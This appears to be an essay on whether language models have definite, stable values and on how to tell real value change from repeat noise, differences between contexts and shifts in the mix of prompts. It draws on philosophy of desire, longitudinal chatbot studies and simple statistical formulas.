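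Changing the bearer of the values helps more. The allotment society's agent kept notes, and it chose slug pellets in January but copper tape in June, although its weights were the same. For that agent, keeping its values from one month to the next is not guaranteed. A defender of the rejoinder could reply that the notes are part of the context, so the rule has not changed.

But the same reasoning would imply that a person's values never change. Leaving chance aside, there is a fixed rule that links everything that could happen to a newborn girl over her life to the choices she would make at forty. If she becomes a gambler at twenty and a Quaker at thirty-five, that rule has stayed the same, yet we would still say her values had changed. We treat years of experience as something that shaped her, but a dinner menu as something she merely responds to.

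A claim about an agent's values needs a similar line between the agent and its circumstances. If the notes are part of the agent and the user's request is part of its circumstances, the agent's values can change without any change to its weights. A model without memory consists only of its weights, so its rule cannot change until someone retrains it.

That makes "its values are the same" trivially true of such a model, which is not what the original argument concludes. To defend the original conclusion, someone would have to show that being a rule from contexts to rankings is not enough to make something a set of values.

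### Variation that follows reasons

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory of choice suggests what else is needed. It holds that a person's preference between two options depends on which properties of the options matter to her and how she weighs those properties against one another. A polite guest may take an apple when the bowl is full but leave the last one because taking it would be rude, even though she likes apples as much as before. Her way of weighing fruit against manners explains both choices.

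Context can also change which properties matter to someone. A man might choose his lunch for its health benefits when his doctor is at the table, and for its taste when she is not. His choices are predictable, but we might doubt how much he values his health.

The Reddit case could be like either of these. If the assistant values giving users what they want, it has a reason to argue for the position that better suits a Reddit post. Changing the order of the options gives it no reason to switch positions. It therefore seems better to require stability only across contexts that give no new reasons, as the earlier definition did. A model could then vary a great deal between tasks and still have definite values.

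Someone can invent a reason for any variation afterwards. They might say, for example, that the model picks whatever comes first because people tend to mention important things first. To guard against this, a researcher should state the supposed reason in advance and then remove it. She could tell the model that the user will be happy with a post on either side, and see whether its choice returns to the one it gave when asked directly.

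The written reasoning that Trhlik and colleagues analysed suggests that the models were doing more than guessing what users want. When writing news articles, the models committed to a winner about halfway through their reasoning, but when writing video scripts or answering the bare question, they waited until the final third. A news article may call for an early verdict, but that is no reason to judge a housing crash more favourably. The task may therefore affect how models deliberate as well as what they take into account.

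People would often fail even the weaker requirement. They choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other, although switching from choosing to pricing gives them no reason to reorder the bets. Mazeika and colleagues, explaining why they record probabilities instead of single choices, mention that framing affects human judgements too. If such variation ruled out definite values, most people would have no definite values on many subjects.

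Requiring instead that a person's values be consistent from one subject to the next would not help. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their survey scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance, both for real survey answers and for answers from models asked to respond as people from those countries. The scores are national averages and don't describe individuals, but few would conclude from these results that a country's people have no values.

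A defender of the second premise could point to the word "largely" and say that people are stable enough while models are not. Trhlik and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so their figures cannot show whether this is true. A defender could also say that people notice when their choices conflict and can change them. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed about their reversals changed an answer. A model can do the same within a conversation, but without memory it cannot carry the change into the next one. This is a real difference between people and many models, but it concerns the ability to revise preferences, so it would support a different premise.

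### Dispositions and interpretations

Theories of desire give a more precise standard than "largely stable". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews several to assess whether AI systems could have beliefs and desires. According to dispositionalism, to desire something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who wants rain is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring rain if her beliefs were true.

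This supports part of the second premise, because giving one answer to one prompt would not be enough for a model to have a desire. But it makes the test depend on beliefs. A woman who dances for rain in one village and seeds clouds in another may want rain in both but have different beliefs about how to get it. Variation in a model's choices counts against a steady desire only if its beliefs, including those about what the user wants, are the same in each case.

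Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can make sense of its behaviour as rational given those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He also requires that attributing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a machine would, which is meant to rule out things like thermometers.

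Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. An interpretationist would credit the agent with a desire because the goal makes sense of many different actions that would otherwise have little to connect them. Varied behavior therefore does not by itself prevent an interpretationist from attributing a desire to an agent.

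Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent's desire consists in having a sentence beginning "You desire that" in its memory. To find out whether the agent had kept the desire, we could start by checking whether the sentence was still there and still guided its plans. A model without memory files has no such sentence to check, and their case for beliefs and desires is mainly about agents that have these files.

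Two interpretations might fit a bare model equally well. One is that the assistant always prefers the cyberattack to the housing crash but writes what suits a Reddit post. The other is that its preference depends on the task. If both predicted everything it would ever do, and neither gave a better explanation, an interpretationist would have no basis for calling only one of them true. Davidson held that there is nothing to learn about a speaker's beliefs beyond what a fully informed interpreter could learn. If this is also true of values, the assistant's values would be indeterminate between the two interpretations. They could still count as unchanged if they had not changed under either interpretation.

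Some theories are much stricter. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so a system that cannot feel pleasure has no desires, however consistent its choices are. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a belief is made up of several kinds of disposition, including dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case. If either theory also applied to values, experiments on stability alone could not show that a model definitely had values.

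### No values, indeterminate values or several sets

A model can lack a single definite set of values in different ways, just as a fruit seller can lack a single definite set of prices. One seller haggles afresh with every customer, so she has no set prices and it makes no sense to ask whether they have gone up. Another charges "about a pound" for a bag of apples. It may be unclear whether a move from 98p to £1.02 counts as a rise, but a move to £3 certainly does. A third has one price list for locals and another for tourists, and we can ask whether either list has changed.

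Stephen Casper, one of Khan's co-authors, comes closest to the view that models resemble the haggler. He told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that he no longer thinks of models as having a stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences, and called them "imitators deep down". If a model simply imitates whatever kind of writer the prompt suggests, its choices may reflect that writer more than any values of its own.

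The paper by Khan and colleagues is more guarded. It describes models' outputs as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning that they depend heavily on the method of asking, but it allows that models may have stable preferences in narrow circumstances. Imitation is also compatible with stability. An actor who played the same kindly doctor in every performance for forty years would be imitating, but audiences could still rely on what the doctor would do. The imitator view supports the argument only if the model imitates different characters in different contexts.

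Mazeika and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that each large model has something like a single scale for valuing outcomes. They argue that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense" and reject the idea that models merely parrot opinions from their training text. Their main evidence is that one set of utilities predicts a model's independently sampled choices. They accept that answers vary with framing, and treat the variation as spread around those utilities. If they are right, a developer can check whether a model's successor has the same values by fitting utilities to the successor's choices and comparing the two sets.

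The disagreement is partly about how much a good fit proves. Mazeika and colleagues think consistent preferences reflect a meaningful notion of value. Casper and co-authors think a forced choice can produce an orderly ranking that disappears when the model may answer "no preference". A dispositionalist could accept both findings and ask for more tests, because a ranking produced by one way of asking is only a small part of what a system is disposed to do.

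Trhlik and colleagues see models as more like the stallholder with separate lists. They write that a model's preferences and values are "only well-defined in the context they were assessed in". If so, we can say definitely whether a model has kept its values in news articles, or in Reddit posts, but not whether it has kept its values in general. Their position therefore supports the original argument less than it might seem to, because a developer can still ask about each context separately.

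A model's values are most plausibly indeterminate, like a price of "about a pound", when it has no clear preference between two options, as was apparently the case for GPT-4o with a car and $3,000. If a successor slightly preferred the car, it would be hard to say whether the model's values had changed. They clearly would have changed if the successor preferred the car even to $10,000, which GPT-4o consistently chose over the car. The same model could have several sets of values on one subject, indeterminate values on another and a single definite ranking on a third.

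### Where preferences shift, and for how long

The third premise is about current models in general, but their stability varies by subject. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's rankings across their five settings in six categories of outcome. The table gives the correlation between whichever two settings agreed least.

| Model | Human lives | Animals | Money | AI resources | The model's own future | World events |
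|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

No model was unstable on every subject. Claude ranked human lives in nearly the same order in every setting, while Qwen3-30B did not. Three models never changed how they ranked outcomes such as being shut down or replaced, but Mistral Small 4 did. The lowest of the ten correlations between pairs of settings partly reflects noise, so it makes the models look less stable than they usually were. Qwen3-30B's rankings of human lives had an average correlation of 0.80 across all ten pairs.

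A ranking that changes between settings can even be a sign of a stable value. The outcomes about human lives differ mainly in the region where a person lives. A model that valued lives equally in every region would have no reason to rank one first, so its ranking would vary by chance between settings. This can't fully explain Qwen3-30B's results, since 34 per cent of its shifts in this category were statistically significant. But a low correlation alone doesn't establish that a model has no definite values on a subject.

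The third premise is therefore too general. It may be true of Qwen3-30B's ranking of lives in different regions, but it is false of the model's preference for a cure for Alzheimer's disease over a large debt, if that preference follows the broad order that held across settings. At most, the argument shows that some questions about whether a model has kept its values have no answer.

The premise may also become less true over time. Khan and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win the approval of the people who rate them, and suggest training for consistent preferences instead. The success of that approach may depend on where the variation comes from. Trhlik and colleagues suspect it comes from pretraining, because they found similar effects in models from three countries whose developers train them differently after that stage. They also found the most variation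 in the most capable model they tested, so greater capability alone may not remove it. Developers may also want to keep some variation, since people who ask for help with a persuasive essay rarely want the same opinion every time.

If models do acquire definite values, comparing the first model that has them with an earlier version will be odd, because the earlier version may not have had any values that could stay the same or change. Similarly, a woman who opposes the death penalty at twenty but had never thought about it at six has not changed her mind.

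## Telling change over time from variation between contexts

Suppose a town's language model recommends a library in January and a playground in June. The model may have changed, the question may have come up in a different context, or the answers may differ only by chance. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much the answers vary when the model stays the same.

Researchers use "drift" for all three cases, which makes their results easy to misread. A model can show two of these kinds of drift within a single day. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses the word for differences between answers to one repeated prompt, and *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses it for the effect of rephrasing benchmark questions.

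### Noise, context and delay

Three quantities matter when checking whether a preference has lasted:

- *Repeat noise* is the difference between answers to an identical prompt at about the same time.
- *Variation between contexts* is the difference between answers to different prompts at about the same time.
- *Difference after a delay* is the difference between answers to an identical prompt on different dates.

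The difference after a delay includes repeat noise, so it is evidence of change only if it is larger than the noise alone. Suppose a model scores the same policy many times, and its scores scatter around a centre with variance σ². If the centre moves by δ between two dates, the average squared difference between two scores is

- 2σ² when both scores come from the same date
- 2σ² + δ² when they come from different dates.

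If these averages are 0.50 and 0.75, then δ² is 0.25 and the centre has moved by half a point. The calculation assumes that the scatter is equally wide on both dates and that the scores are independent of each other.

Variation between contexts does not affect this calculation, because the prompt is the same both times. It is still worth measuring, because it shows how much difference a small accidental change to the prompt could make.

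*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured repeat noise and sensitivity to the prompt separately. Models chose between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers looked for each model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it found exactly as good as the gamble. The table shows how much this figure varied, in tokens, when they repeated the prompt and when they changed details that should not matter.

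| Model | Repeat noise (standard deviation) | Options in the other order | Sure payments shown together or separately | Different answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

One passage of the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these figures are spreads and Opus 5 has the largest, so it is the least stable. If its certainty equivalent fell by one token over a year, a developer would first have to check whether someone had changed how the test presented the options. Such a change would be much less likely to explain the same fall in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

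Mikaelson and colleagues also compared successive OpenAI models. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a level the researchers count as neither seeking nor avoiding risk. They used the same set of question formats for every model, so a shift towards easier or harder formats can't explain the rise.

### When the mix of contexts changes

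Developers often can't keep the contexts the same, because they learn about a model from its answers to whatever people ask. Suppose a developer counts how often a model advises people to admit a mistake at once instead of quietly fixing it first. The model gives this advice 60 per cent of the time when helping with code and 40 per cent of the time in ordinary chat. If the conversations are split evenly between the two, the average is 50 per cent.

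| What changes | Share of coding conversations | Rate in coding | Rate in chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Only the mix | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Only the preferences | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |

In the second row, the average has risen by six points because more programmers have started using the model, but its behavior in each context is unchanged. In the third row, the model has become more likely to own up in coding and less likely to in chat, and the two changes cancel out in the average. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the model had changed in the second row and stayed the same in the third.

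These are changes in how strong the preferences are. The earlier definition depends only on which option the model picks more than half the time, so by that definition the model would have kept its preferences in all four rows. A developer who cares about strength needs to compare the rates.

A formula that demographers use to compare death rates between populations of different ages splits the change in the average into two parts. Let w be a context's share of all conversations and p the rate at which the model picks the option in that context, and let w′ and p′ be the same quantities at the later date. Then, adding up over all contexts,

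change in average = Σ (w′ − w) × (p + p′)/2 + Σ (p′ − p) × (w + w′)/2.

The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the part due to the model's preferences. For the last row of the table, the mix contributes 0.3 × 65 − 0.3 × 35 = 9 points and the preferences contribute 10 × 0.65 − 10 × 0.35 = 3 points, for a total rise of 12 points.

This split is partly a convention. If the developer weighted the change in mix by the old rates, and the change in rates by the old mix, the change in mix would contribute 6 points and the change in preferences none. The remaining 6 points would come from the two changes happening together, since the model became more likely to own up in the context that became more common. The formula above divides those points equally between the two parts.

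Even the preference part can be zero when preferences have changed, as in the third row. Reporting the change in each context is therefore safer, as is averaging the changes without regard to direction, which gives 10 points here.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the contexts. A "coding" category might include both students' homework and repairs to a bank's payment system. If the model gives different advice in these two cases, a rise in the number of students would look like a change in the model's preferences within coding.

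Asking the same questions on every date avoids the problem because the mix of contexts doesn't change, but the results cover only the contexts those questions include. Most of the studies of chatbots over weeks and months take this approach.

### Thirty days of political judgments

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) followed five chatbot configurations from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces and started a new temporary chat each time.

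Twice a day, each chatbot scored 40 actions by recent presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effects on the United States, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. This produced 16,500 judgments. The second run each day came straight after the first and used an identical prompt, so the difference between them measures the noise from repeating a prompt. The table gives average differences in the scores for presidential actions.

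| Comparison | Most configurations | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, scores differed less after 25 days than they did between one company's chatbot and another's. When two configurations scored the same action, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4 per cent of comparisons.

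However, comparing the first two rows overstates the change over time, because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items every day but used the same order for both runs on a given day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, excluding Mistral.

Vasilyev thinks the new order most likely caused the overnight jump, because the jump appeared in every configuration and one more day of news could hardly have changed a judgment about a law passed in 2010. But the order changed every day, so the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of the extra day of news. Running one prompt in a fixed order throughout the month, alongside the shuffled one, would have separated them.

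The slow growth after the first day is better evidence of change over time, since all of those comparisons involve a change of order. It doesn't directly show the size of the change, because Vasilyev averaged absolute differences, and noise can't simply be subtracted from those as it can from squared differences.

### Three changes behind the same names

Some of the larger changes in Vasilyev's data came suddenly. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its interface. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became about three times as long, its confidence fell by about a point out of five, and the average size of its action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The new level lasted for the rest of the month. A graph of average differences against delay makes this sudden change look like steady drift, because longer delays are more likely to span the switch.

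Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed on six days in September and then changed back. On those days, it gave Vasilyev August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of the usual January. Its comments were 16 per cent longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and their effects as smaller. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, it gave January again, and for that day its comments were back to their normal length and it rated the reforms as contested as usual. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name.

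On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and expressed more doubt at both effort settings. Scores of zero, normally at most 2.5 per cent of the total, rose to 8 per cent at high effort and 14 per cent at maximum effort. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5. The change was not visible in the interface or in the model's answers about itself, and its cause is unknown.

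A test on only two dates could have been misleading here. Comparing Opus 5 on 15 September with Opus 5 on 12 October would have suggested that it had become more decisive, but starting from 14 September would have shown little change. Distinguishing a lasting change from a temporary one requires tests on several dates both before and after the suspected change.

Policy judgments are also only a proxy for values. Under the study's prompt, the chatbots had to estimate effects on lives, national income and institutions, relying on evidence instead of political judgment. If a chatbot's score for a vaccination campaign falls, it may be giving less weight to saving lives, or its estimate of the lives saved may have dropped. The chatbots could also search the web, so their information may have changed during the month. The study gives good evidence of how steady such judgments are in one kind of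 prompt, but weaker evidence about the priorities behind them.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in the world

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, found a way to reduce this ambiguity. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, during the American presidential election campaign. Some questions, such as how Americans had debated healthcare before 2024, should have had the same answers throughout. Others, such as who would win, could reasonably get new answers as the campaign went on. A small third group, unrelated to the election, came from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine.

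If answers to questions about the past change, the model or the service around it has probably changed. If only answers about the campaign change, the model may just have received new information. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, so new information was unlikely to explain changes in their answers.

Even so, their answers sometimes shifted abruptly and did not shift back. A shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October matched an update that OpenAI had made under the same model name. Several Claude and GPT models shifted together on 3 September, and Cen and colleagues found no clear cause. The shift also appeared in answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though they had requested a dated version that an ordinary update should not have affected. When rival companies' models change on the same day, the cause may be in the system that sends the questions. Researchers could test for this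 by including a downloaded model whose weights they control. If its answers also shifted, the cause would probably not be a change in the models.

The answers also fluctuated irregularly from day to day, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0 for the models without internet access. Studies therefore still need to measure repeat noise at temperature 0.

A statistically clear shift in a model's answers can also be unimportant. Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the average answer to that question. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the result both before and after 3 September. The later answer added an apology and called such figures speculative, which changed the text but not the model's position.

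Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged. These two trends may be connected, since a model that began slightly left of centre and grew more cautious would appear to move right without coming to favour any right-wing policy. Counting hedged answers separately from those that take a side would help show whether this happened.

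Many of these shifts coincided with new versions, so it would help to question the old and new versions side by side. Researchers can do this with downloadable models, such as the twelve versions of open-source chat models that Fan (2026) audited in *The Moving Target*. They usually can't put new questions to last year's version of an online service. Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore recommends asking models about a wide range of topics every day or week, before anyone knows which answers will matter.

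### Memory and long interactions

An assistant might answer a question differently in June because the service has changed, or because it has stored six months of notes about the person asking. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) attributes changes in models' beliefs over long interactions to accumulating context, and notes that memory amplifies the effect. An assistant that keeps such notes receives even an identically worded question in a different context each time.

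*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's written reasoning changes when it is given stored information about the user. Its 422 questions require a judgment, but the answers should not depend on who is asking. Four models answered each question without this information, and then with a note before the question about the user's age, occupation, disability or another attribute.

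Another model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of eleven categories, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. The researchers then lined up the two sequences of labels and counted the mismatches. If the reasoning went from safety to cost to safety without the note, and from safety to feelings to safety with it, one step in three would differ.

The researchers estimated the noise by comparing repeated answers without any memory. Adding filler words or stray punctuation made no significant difference in the two models they checked, but notes about users had medium to large effects for all ten attributes and all four models. The final answers often still looked reasonable, so a test of the answers alone could have missed the change.

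The experiment separates the effect of memory from noise between repeated runs, but it doesn't measure change over time. Fang and colleagues inserted each note all at once, immediately before a single question. What they call drift is variation between contexts, though it does show how an assistant could come to reason differently as its memory fills up.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, studied memory that builds up gradually. They created about 1,200 characters based on people who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave each character a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B then played the characters in discussions of subjects such as the retirement age and the cost of university.

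Each character took part in about six conversations on average. After each one, the character's memory was updated with a summary of the discussion, including an estimate of how it had affected the character's values. Another model judged which values the character had expressed.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
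| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of two scoring rules. More than half of the characters never had the values the researchers assigned them, so it makes little sense to ask whether they kept them. Comparing assigned values with final ones could easily make this early failure look like drift. For example, 10.3 per cent of characters started with a traditional, survival-oriented profile, but by the end the judge placed 37.2 per cent of Gemini's characters in that group.

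The low rates of drift may also be somewhat misleading, because Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. With only about six conversations per character, the overlap could hide some of the later change.

This study does not separate drift from a changed context either. The weights stayed fixed while the memory grew, and the characters met new partners and discussed different topics. The researchers did not report what happened when they cleared a character's memory. To separate these influences, they could ask every character the same set of questions at the start and at the end, and ask the final set in three ways:

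- with the accumulated memory
- with no memory
- with equally long notes about something irrelevant.

If removing the memory restored the original answers, the memory had caused the change. If irrelevant notes had the same effect as the real ones, the length of the prompt would explain the change better than anything the character had discussed. Whether a change caused by notes counts as a change in the agent's values depends on whether the notes are part of the agent, as with the allotment society.

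Each set of questions should also have its own conversation, because a model's behaviour can match what it has just written about itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found this effect for flattery.

### What a claim has to specify

"The model's values have stayed the same" leaves out most of what we would need to check it. A testable claim has to specify at least five things. The table again uses the example of advice about owning up to mistakes.

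| Part of the claim | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The default assistant that a company offers under one product name, with memory switched off | One person tests the product and another tests an old copy of the weights |
| Contexts | 200 coding prompts and 200 chat prompts, the same on both dates | A change in the mix looks like a change in preference |
| Method of asking | A choice between owning up at once and fixing the mistake first, with each option listed first half the time | A new order or answer format looks like a change over time |
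| Time span | 1 March to 1 September, with a test every week | A temporary episode looks like a lasting change |
| Tolerance | The rate of owning up moves by no more than 10 percentage points in either context | People disagree afterwards about whether a small change counts |

The method of asking includes how researchers turn answers into results. Chetvergov and colleagues tie each result to the prompt, the answer format, the order of the options, the scoring software and the share of answers that software could use. If the scoring software changes between March and September, researchers should rescore the March answers with the new version.

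The tolerance determines how many answers a test needs. Suppose the model advises owning up in 60 of 100 coding answers in March and 70 of 100 in September. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. A rise of 10 points is only about one and a half times that, so chance could easily have produced it. With 400 answers on each date the standard error would be half as large, and the same rise would be hard to put down to chance.

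Failing to find a change is also different from showing that a preference stayed the same. If the rate were 60 per cent of 400 answers in March and 62 per cent of 400 in September, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. That supports the claim that the preference stayed within 10 points in coding, but not within 5. To support the stricter claim, a developer would have to collect more answers, and should choose the tolerance before seeing any of them.
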